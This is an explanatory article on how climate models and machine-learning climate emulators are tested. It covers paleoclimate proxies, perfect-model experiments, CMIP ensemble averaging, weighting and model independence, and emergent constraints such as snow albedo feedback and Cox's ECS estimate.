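Nobody measured temperature or rainfall in the distant past, so researchers infer them from natural traces called proxies. For the ice age, ClimateBench v2 uses large collections of marine proxies for sea surface temperature and pollen for temperature on land. For later rainfall in Africa, it uses pollen and evidence of former lake levels.

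At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, the planet was 5 to 7°C colder than now and ice sheets covered far more land. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 before industrialisation. A standard formula gives the forcing from that difference:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(190 ÷ 284) = −2.15 W/m²

A doubling of carbon dioxide gives 3.7 W/m² in the same formula, so the ice-age forcing was 58% as large and in the opposite direction. If cooling is proportional to forcing, a model with an ECS of 3°C would cool by 1.7°C from carbon dioxide alone, and one with an ECS of 5.2°C would cool by 3.0°C. The ice sheets cooled the planet further by reflecting sunlight, and a more sensitive model amplifies that effect as well. By this rough estimate, a total forcing that cooled the first model by 6°C would cool the second by more than 10°C, which is well outside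 the range that proxies support.

CESM2, the second version of NCAR's Community Earth System Model, has an ECS of 5.2°C, above the 2 to 5°C range that the IPCC considers very likely. A model can match today's climate well and still have such a high ECS. In the trial on the years since 2015, CESM2 was one of the two models that best matched the spatial pattern of the recent climate. Simulating the last ice age exposed the problem better. Watson-Parris and colleagues credit work on the Last Glacial Maximum, published by Zhu and others in 2022, with helping to explain why CESM2 is so sensitive. The high sensitivity was an unintended consequence of flaws in the model's microphysics, the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals. Because the ice age has proved so useful, ClimateBench v2 makes it a compulsory test, while two warmer periods are optional.

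How much the flaw matters depends on the date of the projection. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which was part of a study of CESM2, researchers changed the model's ECS but hardly changed its TCR. CESM2's projections for 2050 may therefore be better than its ECS suggests.

Past climates can also test models on features other than global temperature. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, differences in Earth's orbit changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons, and monsoon rain reached far into the Sahara. The global average temperature was close to that of 1850, but the change in African rainfall was among the largest in the proxy records. Successive generations of models have underestimated this change. ClimateBench v2 requires only that a model simulate an increase of at least half a millimetre of rain a day, averaged across North Africa in summer.

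### How far past climates resemble a warmer one

Temperatures inferred from proxies are much less certain than thermometer readings, so they are more useful for excluding extreme models than for choosing between moderate ones. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite some evidence that models with an ECS above 5°C or below 2°C produce past climates that conflict with the proxies.

Proxies are also scattered unevenly around the globe, and some researchers fill the gaps by combining proxy data with climate model simulations. The resulting maps partly reflect the models used to make them, so a model that matches such a map may only be matching other models. For this reason, ClimateBench v2 generally uses the raw proxy data.

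Testing a model on a past climate also requires knowing what forced that climate. Watson-Parris and colleagues consider greenhouse gas levels and the Earth's orbit too uncertain for periods more than 800,000 years ago, which excludes the mid-Pliocene and the early Eocene, two warm periods with more carbon dioxide than in 1850. The best-known warm period that remains is the Last Interglacial, about 127,000 years ago, which was only about 0.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, mainly because of the Earth's orbit. Researchers therefore have good data on a much colder climate and on a slightly warmer one whose warmth had a different cause, but poor data on the kind of climate the projections describe.

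Ice age cooling was also not the exact reverse of greenhouse warming. How much energy the planet gains or loses per degree depends on where the temperature changes, and the ice age had its own geographical pattern of cooling. Recent work that allows for this pattern gives lower estimates of climate sensitivity from the same evidence. A model could therefore simulate the right amount of ice age cooling and still have feedbacks that are wrong for a warmer world. ClimateBench v2 compares regional patterns of temperature change as well as the global average to make such accidental success less likely.

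### Predicting the future of a simulated world

Because nobody can observe a much warmer world, researchers test prediction methods on simulated ones. In a perfect-model experiment, they treat a climate model as the real Earth. They give a prediction method data only from the model's simulated past, use it to predict the model's future, and compare the prediction with what the model simulated. The exercise with the Norwegian model was a perfect-model experiment. AI researchers do something similar when they plant a known answer in a system and check whether a method can find it.

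ClimateBench v2 uses the design mainly for machine-learning models. These train on a climate model's simulation of the historical period, then must predict daily temperature and rainfall under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario. A method could get one future right by luck, especially if that future differs little from the past, so the benchmark provides three climate models to predict, with climate sensitivities of about 5.2, 3.6 and 2.3°C. A method that had only learned a typical amount of warming could not get all three right, but only the first model is compulsory.

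Success would show that the method can work out a simulated planet's response from its history. The method might still fail on the real planet, because the simulated planets may all lack the same process. Every CMIP6 model in the trial underestimated the growth of the energy imbalance. A method could predict all of those models perfectly and repeat their shared error in its forecast for the Earth. The experiment is most useful when a method fails, since a method that cannot predict a simplified planet is unlikely to do better on the real one.

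Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, tested three machine-learning weather models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All three were trained on weather since 1979. The team ran a ten-day forecast from each day of a simulated 2049 in which the world was 2.9°C warmer than before industrialisation. Typical errors were about as small as in forecasts for 2023.

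The models did less well on average temperature. AIFS's forecasts cooled by 0.04°C a day and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07°C, towards the colder climate the models were trained on, although Pangu-Weather's also cooled by 0.03°C a day in present conditions. GraphCast kept the global average steady, but only because too much cooling over land offset too much warming over the tropical oceans. A drift of this size makes little difference to a ten-day forecast but would matter a great deal in a projection that runs for decades.

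This experiment also shows that testing a method on simulated data can make it look more accurate than it is. For the first two days, AIFS made smaller errors in the simulated 2049 than in the real 2023. Rackow and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation came from a physics-based model closely related to the one that produced the data they used to fine-tune AIFS.

### When lower error does not mean a better response

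In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) built an ocean emulator and tested it on a past climate using the perfect-model design. The emulator is a neural network that imitates the ocean in a slower physics-based model. They trained it on about 290 years of CESM2's pre-industrial simulation, then gave it the winds, heat flows and sunlight from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation. They compared its output with CESM2's own mid-Holocene ocean, so the test involved no proxies and no uncertainty about past forcing.

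They chose the mid-Holocene because its conditions are new to the emulator without being extreme, so a failure there can't be blamed on unprecedented heat. In any region, at most 0.01% of the temperature and salinity values fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of doubled carbon dioxide.

The results were mixed. The emulator scored 0.84 for the changed seasons at the surface of the tropical Pacific, on a scale where 1 means two patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It scored 0.01 for the long-term global response to the new conditions at depths of 200 to 1,000 metres.

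Subel and Zanna also tested whether the emulator succeeded because it had learned how the ocean works. They trained a second network that received the surface conditions but no information about the state of the ocean. This network scored 0.88 on the changed underwater pattern of strong El Niño events, almost the same as the emulator's 0.89, so the emulator's success there is not evidence that it had learned the ocean's dynamics. The emulator scored 0.87 on the changed seasons in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, while the second network scored only 0.27. This success is better evidence that the emulator had learned the dynamics, because the surface conditions alone could not produce it.

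Developers save versions of a network as training proceeds and commonly keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the same climate. Subel and Zanna's most important finding is that versions that looked equally good by this measure clearly differed in how well they handled a changed climate. They took versions from four training runs, two on pre-industrial data and two on mid-Holocene data, and compared each version's error with its skill at predicting the response to the other climate. If lower error went with greater skill, the rank correlation between the two would be strongly negative. The four correlations lay between about +0.1 and +0.9 in the Pacific and between −0.5 and +0.7 in the Atlantic. With so few runs, Subel and Zanna draw no strong conclusions from the signs of the correlations.

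Longer training could even make the emulators worse. Earlier in training, the two emulators trained on pre-industrial data scored between 0.44 and 0.70 in the Pacific. Their average scores later fell to 0.21 and 0.12 there, and to about zero in the Atlantic. A developer who watched only the standard error could have missed the decline.

Subel and Zanna discovered the decline through the mid-Holocene test, then took the pre-industrial emulator's main results from an early version, before it began. They are open about this and did not pick the best version for any region. But because they had used the mid-Holocene test to help decide which versions to report, it was no longer a fully independent test of those versions. A fully independent test would need a climate that had played no part in the choice.

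## Combining many models, and how far their agreement counts

The tests described so far mostly judge models one at a time, but a government planning for 2100 usually sees the average and range of several dozen models. Modelling centres produce these ensembles through CMIP, in which they all run the same experiments. The average tends to be more accurate than most of the individual models, and readers often treat the range as a margin of error. How far they can rely on either depends on how the models came to be included and how much they have in common.

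### What a CMIP ensemble contains

In each round of CMIP, the centres use the same inputs and publish their results in a common format. Besides control runs, hindcasts and future scenarios, they run an experiment in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. Researchers use it to estimate and compare the models' equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The simulated planet's energy imbalance shrinks as it warms, so they plot the imbalance against the warming over 150 years, fit a line and extend it to zero imbalance. They then halve the warming at that point, because a quadrupling is two doublings.

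Running the same experiments on different models makes it easier to find out why they disagree, which Taylor and colleagues (2012) listed among the aims of CMIP5. A collection of models can help with this even if it isn't representative. But the range of its results is a poor guide to uncertainty unless the models cover the plausible possibilities in reasonable proportions.

The CMIP3 ensemble had 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Its membership depended on which centres had the interest and resources to take part, according to *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009). Most centres submitted only the version they thought best. The ensemble is therefore a set of best guesses, and it may leave out unlikely but possible outcomes because nobody set out to build the most extreme model the evidence would allow. Researchers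 can explore more extreme possibilities by varying the parameters of a single model. Some have run tens of thousands of versions this way, but they all share that model's basic structure.

The choice of models can also distort the range. In CMIP3, temperatures in 2100 appeared more uncertain under two lower emissions scenarios than under the highest one, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This happened because fewer centres had run the highest scenario. Among the models that had run all three, the spread under the lower scenarios was much smaller.

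### Why the average usually does well

For several generations of models, the ensemble average has matched most features of the present climate better than any single model. Part of the explanation is arithmetic:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − variance of the models

Averaging models helps most when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the real temperature is 14°C and two models give 13 and 16°C. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, but the squared error of their average, 14.5°C, is only 0.25. If the models had given 15 and 16°C, their squared errors would still have been 1 and 4, but the squared error of their average would have been 2.25.

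The best model for any one feature may still beat the average, but the average does better over many features because a model that is excellent on Arctic temperature may be poor on tropical rain. Knutti and colleagues also found that, for present-day temperature, averaging a few good models was more accurate than averaging all of them.

Averaging can hide changes as well as errors. If one model moves a band of rain north and another moves it south, their average shows little change in rainfall, even though both project a large one. The real change is then likely to be bigger than the average shows.

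### Two readings of the same spread

An ensemble can be interpreted in two ways. The first treats each model as the truth plus an independent error, like repeated measurements of a table's length, so the average gets closer to the truth as models are added. The second treats the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the models. The truth could then lie anywhere a model might, and adding models would define the range better without narrowing it.

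The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued for the second reading in a 2010 paper. On their blog, julesandjames (2010), Annan applied both readings to the climate sensitivities of the CMIP3 models. On the first reading, each model is equally likely to be too high or too low, so about half of them should lie on each side of the truth, and the truth should fall near the middle of the list. This gave a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4°C, which he considered absurdly narrow. The second reading gave 2.1 to 4.4°C. He also objected that, if the first reading were right, scientists could make nearly perfect predictions by building more models, without any new theory or observations.

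Annan and Hargreaves tested the second reading with a rank histogram. If nine models each give a temperature for the same place, and these are sorted from coldest to warmest, the observed temperature can fall in one of ten positions: below all nine, between any two neighbours, or above all nine. If the truth behaves like one more model, about 10% of observations from many places should fall in each position. Too many at the ends would mean that the ensemble is too narrow, and too many in the middle would mean that it is too wide.

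For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the CMIP3 histograms were close to flat. They bulged slightly in the middle, so the ensemble was, if anything, too wide. This was good evidence against the common worry that the models were too alike for their range to include the truth. But the test used the present climate, and Annan acknowledged that it did not show that the projections were good.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, also reject the second reading. Treating reality as one more model assumes that the models do not systematically miss any process in the real climate. If scientists can name even one missing process that affects the result, the models' range understates the uncertainty. Williamson and Sansom would let reality differ from the models by an extra amount. Researchers must estimate this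 amount from their judgement about the physics, because the models cannot supply it, and state it openly. This seems the most defensible position for projections, even though the CMIP3 histograms looked good.

### Shared ancestry and the effective number of models

Modelling centres usually build a new model by revising their previous one, and sometimes take whole components from another centre. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, traced the resulting relationships between models from their output alone. They measured how much the models' patterns of temperature or rainfall differed in control runs, then grouped the most similar models first and joined the groups step by step into a tree. Models from the same institution were close together in the tree, as were successive versions of a model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

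Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman extended the work to CMIP5 in a second paper, *Climate model genealogy* (2013). The new ensemble agreed better with observations than its predecessors and no longer included the poorest models. But most of the models were still closely tied to earlier versions, and some shared ideas and code with other models. They concluded that this interdependence makes ensembles harder to interpret and goes largely unnoticed.

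Models can share errors even when they share no code. Their grids may all be too coarse to represent mountains or the cold water that rises along some coasts, and their parameterisations may rest on the same incomplete theory. Knutti and colleagues found that the CMIP3 models' errors in present-day temperature were mostly positively correlated, with correlations reaching 0.9 for some pairs from the same institution.

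A formula shows how much such correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. If N models have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of models = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The average of the N models is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 30 ÷ 9.7, or about 3. Most of the benefit comes early:

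| Models | Effective number at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 3.3 |

However many models the centres add, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3. The CMIP3 temperature errors levelled off similarly. The average improved considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. Knutti and colleagues calculated that about half the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality. The remaining share is √ρ in the formula, or 55% for a correlation of 0.3, so that value is realistic for temperature. The formula applies to any forecasts with correlated errors, including forecasts of AI progress.

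Even completely unrelated models would have correlated errors, because researchers measure all of them against the same reality. If the real temperature lies near the cold end of what the models simulate, most of them will be too warm together. When the truth is one more draw from the ensemble, this effect alone produces an average correlation of 0.5. A low effective number therefore shows that averaging more models gains little, but it is not a count of separate research efforts and does not prove that the models were copied from each other. Nobody knows whether correlations measured in today's climate will hold for projections of a warmer one.

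### What agreement can support

All the CMIP models project warming when carbon dioxide rises, but the amount varies widely. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among models can support the causal core they share, in this case the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The models combine that core with different treatments of clouds, oceans and vegetation. If warming appears whichever treatment the modellers choose, it is unlikely to be a by-product of one cloud formula. Besides agreement, Lloyd relies on the models' match with many kinds of observation and the separate evidence for their parts.

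Another philosopher, Wendy Parker, argued in 2011 that agreement alone does not show that a projection is likely to be true. It would if scientists had good reason to think that at least one model in the ensemble was right about that projection, because if one is right and all agree, all are right. For many projections nobody has shown this, and assembling an ensemble from whatever models centres have does not guarantee that any of them is right.

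Agreement among models is much weaker evidence when the models share errors. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of wrongly projecting that a region will become drier. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together in about one case in 3,000, but if the errors all come from the same faulty formula, this will happen in one case in five.

Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to, because someone can accept the support for a shared mechanism and still doubt a particular number. Together, the CMIP models can be good evidence that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet but poor evidence of how much it will warm.

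### The models that ran too hot

For years, the IPCC mostly gave each model equal weight, a practice known as model democracy. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), by five climate scientists, explains that this produced reasonable estimates of uncertainty largely because the models' range of climate sensitivities was consistent with the range from other evidence. In CMIP6, the two ranges no longer matched. About 18% of the new models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5.

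A briefing note from CLEX (2021), an Australian climate research centre, compared the models with a likely ECS range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which a major review had derived from several lines of evidence. Seventeen models were above that range and only five were below it.

Meanwhile, the evidence from outside the ensemble had improved, and the IPCC narrowed its likely range for ECS from 1.5–4.5°C in its fifth assessment to 2.5–4°C in its sixth. RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, noted that the spread of the models had grown over the same period. The spread therefore cannot be a direct measure of scientific uncertainty, which had shrunk.

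The sixth assessment based its estimates of ECS and the transient climate response (TCR) on process studies, observed warming and past climates, and did not use the IPCC's compilation of CMIP6 sensitivities as direct evidence. To project global temperature, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections for how well each model matched observed warming. It then combined that average with results from a much simpler model set to the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, the resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain CMIP6 average.

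This solved the problem for global temperature, but researchers studying floods, harvests or heatwaves still needed the output of full models. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Climate simulations*, the journal comment that the Carbon Brief article was based on, that many of these researchers were still averaging every model. Findings that climate change would be "worse than we thought" were often due to the hot models.

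Their simplest remedy is to keep only models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. This excludes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the assessed warming. The remaining models agree more closely with each other, but this is not new evidence for that warming, because researchers selected them for having a TCR in that range.

The other remedy uses every model but compares them at the same amount of warming instead of the same date. To study rainfall in a world 2°C warmer, researchers take each model's output from the years when that model reaches 2°C. A hot model gets there too early, but its rainfall at that temperature may still be realistic. Researchers then estimate separately when the real world will reach 2°C. The method is imperfect because some effects also depend on how fast the warming happens or where aerosols are.

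Hausfather and colleagues want to keep the hot models, because a very high sensitivity remains possible and these models are useful for studying the unlikely outcomes that would do the most damage. Sensitivity also matters little to some regional questions, such as future drought in the south-western United States, where the large uncertainty has mostly other causes.

### Weighting by performance and independence

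Screening either keeps a model or drops it. A more gradual method gives more weight to models that match observations and less to models that resemble others in the ensemble:

weight = exp(−(D ÷ a)²) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(−(S ÷ b)²) over the other models)

Here D is the model's distance from observations and S is its distance from each of the other models. The constants a and b set how quickly the weights respond to those distances. Brunner (2021) explains the method with extreme cases. A perfect match with observations makes the top of the fraction 1, and a model of a fantasy planet would make it nearly zero. If an ensemble contains the same model twice, each copy adds 1 to the bottom of the other's fraction, so each gets half the weight.

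Suppose two identical models project 4.0°C of warming and a third, unrelated one projects 2.5°C. The plain average is 3.5°C. Halving the weight of each identical model, so that the pair counts as one, lowers the average to 3.25°C. If the pair also matches observations less well than the third model, and its weight is halved again for that reason, the average falls to 3.0°C.

The result depends on the constants. If a is too small, nearly all the weight goes to one model, and if it is too large, poor models count almost as much as good ones. Researchers can check their choices with a perfect-model experiment, in which an older model stands in for the real Earth. In one such test, with CMIP5 models as stand-ins, weighting the CMIP6 models improved the skill of their projections by about 17% on average over equal weights. The stand-ins were related to the models being weighted, so the gain for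 the real climate could well be smaller.

Similarity between models is also not a clear sign of dependence. Two models may be similar because one is partly based on the other, or because both are close to the truth. Hausfather and colleagues expect models to converge as they become more realistic. If so, a formula that measures dependence from output alone would give some models less weight because they are accurate.

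Choosing which observations to judge the models against is harder still. Knutti and colleagues ranked the CMIP3 models on 37 features of the present climate and kept the better half. The rainfall projections of these models differed from one another almost as much as those of a randomly chosen half. Very small groups of models can also seem to agree more than they do, because the standard deviation of two models understates the real spread by about 20% on average.

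Observed warming is more informative about future warming, so the IPCC could use it to adjust global temperature projections. Watson-Parris and colleagues (2026) find no comparably robust method for rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extremes, and report that equal weighting of models persists despite growing evidence against it. Researchers can also use observations through regressions across an ensemble, which the next section explains.

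### Models that learned from the same record

Machine-learning models can be closely related through their training data even when their designs differ. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five machine-learning models of the atmosphere with five physics-based models from CMIP6. All ten received sea surface temperatures as input. The machine-learning models had all trained on the same 1979 to 2014 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

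The machine-learning models agreed with each other much more closely than the physics-based models did. The variance between their monthly temperatures over land was 0.73 K², compared with 2.18 K². Landsberg and colleagues think this is because the machine-learning models had all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. The variance was almost the same, at 0.69 K², in the years from 2015 to 2024, which the developers had held back from training.

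The machine-learning models agreed less in runs with oceans 2°C warmer. The variance between them roughly doubled to 1.42 K², although with only five models this estimate is rough and the variance could be as low as 0.78 K². As a group they warmed too little, and one, ACE2.1-ERA5, simulated cooling near the ground over much of the world's land. Their agreement on the held-out decade did not indicate that this would happen, because that decade resembled the training period much more closely than the warmer runs did.

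For past climate, the physics-based ensemble's temperatures covered too wide a range compared with ERA5. The machine-learning ensemble's range was too narrow but closer to the right width. Some advantage was to be expected, since the machine-learning models were built to imitate ERA5. An ensemble can therefore have nearly the right spread for the climate it was trained on and still be a poor guide to how wrong its members may be in a warmer one.

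## Using present observations to narrow projections

Disagreement between climate models can help narrow projections. If the models that simulate a strong version of some process today also project a large change later, then measuring the real process gives a clue to the size of the real change. Researchers call this an emergent constraint. The relation "emerges" only across an ensemble of models, because each model supplies a single point. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) lists more than 50 published examples, which cover clouds, snow, rainfall, the carbon cycle and warming itself.

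### From a line to an estimate

Researchers first choose an observable quantity x and a projected quantity y. They take both from every model, plot one point per model and fit a straight line:

y = a + b × x + error

They then put the real, measured value of x into the line and read off y. The result is uncertain because the measurement has an error, with standard deviation σx, and because the models scatter around the line, with standard deviation σe. If the two are independent, their variances add:

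variance of y = b² × σx² + σe²

The slope b appears in the formula because a steep line magnifies any error in x.

As an invented example, suppose a = 1, b = 2 and the models scatter around the line by 0.4. If the real x is 1.0 ± 0.2, the estimate of y is 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.0. Its variance is 4 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32, so its standard deviation is just under 0.6. Suppose modelling centres then release a new generation of models, and the fit gives a = 2.9, b = 0.5 and a scatter of 0.9. The same observation now gives 3.4 ± 0.9. The table also shows the spread of the models' y values without any observation, assuming that x varies between models by 0.5 in both generations.

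| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | y = 1 + 2x | y = 2.9 + 0.5x |
| Scatter around the line | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Spread of y without the observation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| **Estimate with x = 1.0 ± 0.2** | **3.0 ± 0.6** | **3.4 ± 0.9** |

The observation nearly halves the uncertainty in the first generation of models but barely reduces it in the second, even though the measurement of x is the same. The original ± 0.6 did not account for this difference because the formula assumes the fitted line is correct.

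Even a perfect measurement of x leaves the scatter of y around the line. If x and y have a correlation of r, that scatter is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of y, which is 44% when r is 0.9 and 80% when r is 0.6. A correlation that looks fairly strong on a plot may therefore narrow a projection very little.

### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

The oldest well-established constraint concerns albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. When snow melts, it exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms the air further. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change*, found that models' estimates of the strength of this feedback differed by a factor of three. But the same feedback occurs every spring, when satellites can observe it.

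For each of 17 climate models, x was the change in albedo over northern land from April to May, divided by the change in temperature between the two months. y was the change in April albedo between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries, also per degree of warming. The correlation was 0.92 and the slope of the line was nearly one, so a model whose land lost 1% of albedo per degree in spring also lost about 1% per degree under climate change.

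Hall and Qu then compared the models with nearly 20 years of satellite data. The feedback was close to the observed range in three models, too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellites measured reflected light at a single visible wavelength, and converting this to total reflected sunlight may have introduced errors. However, the measured change in albedo from April to May would have to be double the true change for the weakest models to be realistic.

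This is the strongest case for the method because x and y measure the same process. Snow cover also adjusts to temperature so quickly that a few weeks of spring warming show its response. A forest's store of carbon adjusts over many years, so its reaction to one warm year shows how fast carbon is flowing in or out. Researchers also need to know how long the adjustment takes to infer the final change.

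The snow relation has held in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, according to Williamson and colleagues. They also note that the models' disagreement about spring snow has not shrunk much since Hall and Qu published their result. Modellers can use a sound constraint to identify which models are wrong, but they still have to find the faulty formula and fix it.

A similar relation for Arctic sea ice links the summer retreat of the ice to the feedback from long-term melting. It begins to break down in the second half of this century, when most models have no summer ice left. A shared mechanism makes a constraint credible only while that mechanism operates.

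### Climate sensitivity from yearly fluctuations

Researchers have proposed more constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) than on any other quantity. Peter Cox and colleagues published one of the best known in 2018, using small year-to-year variations in global temperature.

Their reasoning resembles that for a weight on a spring. If the spring is weak, a steady push moves the weight a long way, and random knocks make it swing widely and return slowly. A sensitive climate likewise has a weak tendency to return to balance, so its temperature should fluctuate more and take longer to recover. Cox's team combined the two signs in one number:

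Ψ = s ÷ √(−ln α)

Here s is the standard deviation of yearly global temperature and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. If s were 0.11°C and α were 0.5, Ψ would be 0.13.

Williamson and Sansom refitted the relation in the CMIP5 models and obtained an intercept of 1.23, a slope of 12.06 and a scatter of 0.59°C. The observed Ψ is 0.13 ± 0.016, so the estimate and its variance are:

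ECS = 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13 = 2.8°C

variance = (12.06 × 0.016)² + 0.59² = 0.04 + 0.35 = 0.39

The standard deviation is therefore 0.62°C, and the range with a 66% chance of containing the true value is 2.2 to 3.4°C, the same as Cox's team reported. About 90% of the variance comes from the models' scatter around the line. Better thermometers would hardly narrow the range, so the estimate's reliability depends almost entirely on whether the line is right for the real climate.

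The result provoked debate, partly about the physics. The underlying theory strictly applies only to systems that respond linearly and stay close to equilibrium, but the temperature record comes from a warming climate. The full derivation also divides by the size of the random disturbances, but Ψ does not, so a model with unusually strong disturbances could have a high Ψ without a high sensitivity. Taking the slope from climate models reduces these problems, but only if the models fluctuate for the same reasons as the real planet.

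Williamson and Sansom object on statistical grounds that the calculation leaves out the extra uncertainty, described in the previous section, from processes that all the models miss. If that uncertainty were 0.5°C, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the 66% range would widen to 2.0 to 3.6°C. The constraint would then add little to the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

Other constraints on ECS give different answers. Those based on clouds tend to give values between 3.5 and 4.1°C. One based on the mixing of air over tropical oceans gives 4.5°C, while one based on the position of a southern wind belt gives 2.5°C. These estimates cannot all be right, so the choice of the observed variable x evidently adds uncertainty that is not included in the error range of any single regression.

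### Future warming from the recent trend

Observed warming is a more direct guide to future warming. Tokarska and colleagues (2020) used each CMIP6 model's warming from 1981 to 2017 as x and its later warming as y. Aerosol forcing changed little after the 1970s, so strong aerosol cooling can mask less of the effect of high climate sensitivity in this period than in the full record.

The models that warmed fastest in recent decades were the least consistent with observations. Tokarska's team and another group, led by Femke Nijsse, estimated the transient climate response (TCR) in this way. Williamson and colleagues give their results as 1.60 and 1.68°C, compared with a median of 1.95°C for the CMIP6 models. They attribute most of the difference between the two studies to the choice of years. An earlier study had obtained 1.67°C from the CMIP5 models, so the estimate barely changed when a new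 and hotter generation of models arrived, unlike the invented y in the table above.

By the proportionality rule, the correction lowers the warming projected for a forcing of 5.5 W/m² from 2.9°C with the CMIP6 median TCR to 2.4–2.5°C with the constrained values. The IPCC's best estimate of TCR, 1.8°C, draws on more kinds of evidence and lies between the constrained values and the CMIP6 median.

The main weakness is internal variability, because there is only one observed trend. If chance had made the planet warm 10% less than its forcing implied, a proportional relation would give a TCR of 1.6°C when the true value was about 1.8°C. Internal variability also makes the fitted slope too shallow when a model has supplied only one run, because it adds random error to the models' x values.

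Tuning creates another difficulty, because a model tuned to the observed warming will roughly match the recent trend whatever it projects for the future. As more centres tune their models this way, the trend becomes less useful for distinguishing between them, so it works best as a constraint on models developed without using it.

### Finding a line by looking for one

A climate model produces thousands of variables, but an ensemble contains a few dozen models at most. Peter Caldwell and colleagues warned in 2014 that searching through so many variables will turn up strong correlations by chance.

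Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of fake models, each a random number generator with 100 output variables. The variables form 4,950 pairs, none of them related. With 30 such models, about 25 pairs should still have a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, by chance. With 10 models, about as many should have one stronger than 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to a search for relations across a few dozen AI models.

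The review says that if a search finds many constraints at the 90% confidence level, about one in ten will be invalid, which is too optimistic. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real. Even if they find all 50, 10% of the other 950 will also pass the test, so 95 of the 145 apparent constraints will be false. The proportion depends on how many candidates are real, which nobody knows.

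This problem can arise without an automated search. Researchers may try several periods, regions or definitions of x and publish the one that fits best. Many groups may also test one idea each, with only the successes appearing in journals. Readers then see a strong correlation and a sensible explanation, but not the failed attempts.

### What happened when new models arrived

Researchers used CMIP6 to test relations found in earlier ensembles. In 2020, Manuel Schlund and colleagues checked a range of published constraints on ECS and found that most predicted sensitivity less well in the new models than in the old ones. The review reports on seven of these constraints: three remained statistically significant, two no longer had any value, and two, including Cox's, were indeterminate. The constraints also tended to give higher ECS values when fitted to the new models.

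Clouds seem to be the main reason. Caldwell's team had shown in 2018 that the CMIP5 models differed enormously in how low clouds and other sunlight-reflecting clouds responded to warming, and that these differences largely determined which models had a high ECS. Almost anything related to those clouds would also correlate with ECS, so several constraints that looked independent may have reflected the same difference between models. When centres introduced new cloud formulas for CMIP6, many of the relations weakened together.

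Rainfall projections have had the same problem as estimates of climate sensitivity. Two constraints had together lowered the estimated increase in global rainfall from 2.6% to 1.8% per degree of warming. In CMIP6, one of the relations behind these constraints was weaker and the other had disappeared. A planner relying on the lower figure could not have foreseen this from its stated uncertainty.

A constraint that holds in a new generation of models is not necessarily valid either. One of the three that held links ECS to the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. It has been significant in three generations, but nobody has given a plausible reason for the link. Another is based on mixing over tropical oceans. When researchers varied the parameters of individual models, its relation with ECS appeared only with certain formulas for rising air, which casts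 doubt on the proposed mechanism.

Shared code makes both the original relation and the later test look stronger than they are. A regression treats each model as independent evidence, but many models are closely related, as the previous section showed. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 or stronger would arise by chance about once in 200 attempts. If those 30 models amounted to only 10 independent ones, it would arise about once in seven attempts. Newer models also reuse code from older ones, so a relation may persist because the same formula produced it in both generations.

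Some researchers keep only one model from each centre, which helps, but models from different centres can still share borrowed code. The right size of correction is unclear, because models that share much of their code can still have very different values of x and y.

### A correct line that gives the wrong answer

A relation can be genuine in every model and still mislead if the models share an error. Williamson and colleagues give the example of rain that evaporates from leaves before reaching the soil. Many models simulate too little of this evaporation, and modellers may compensate by making plants release too much water from the soil, so that total evaporation is right.

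Suppose that a constraint uses the water released by plants as x, and that in the models x is too high for any given total. When researchers insert the true, lower value, they read y from the wrong point on the line, which biases their estimate. More accurate measurements would not help, because the error is in the models. This is a reason to ask how modellers arrived at x, as well as how closely x and y are related.

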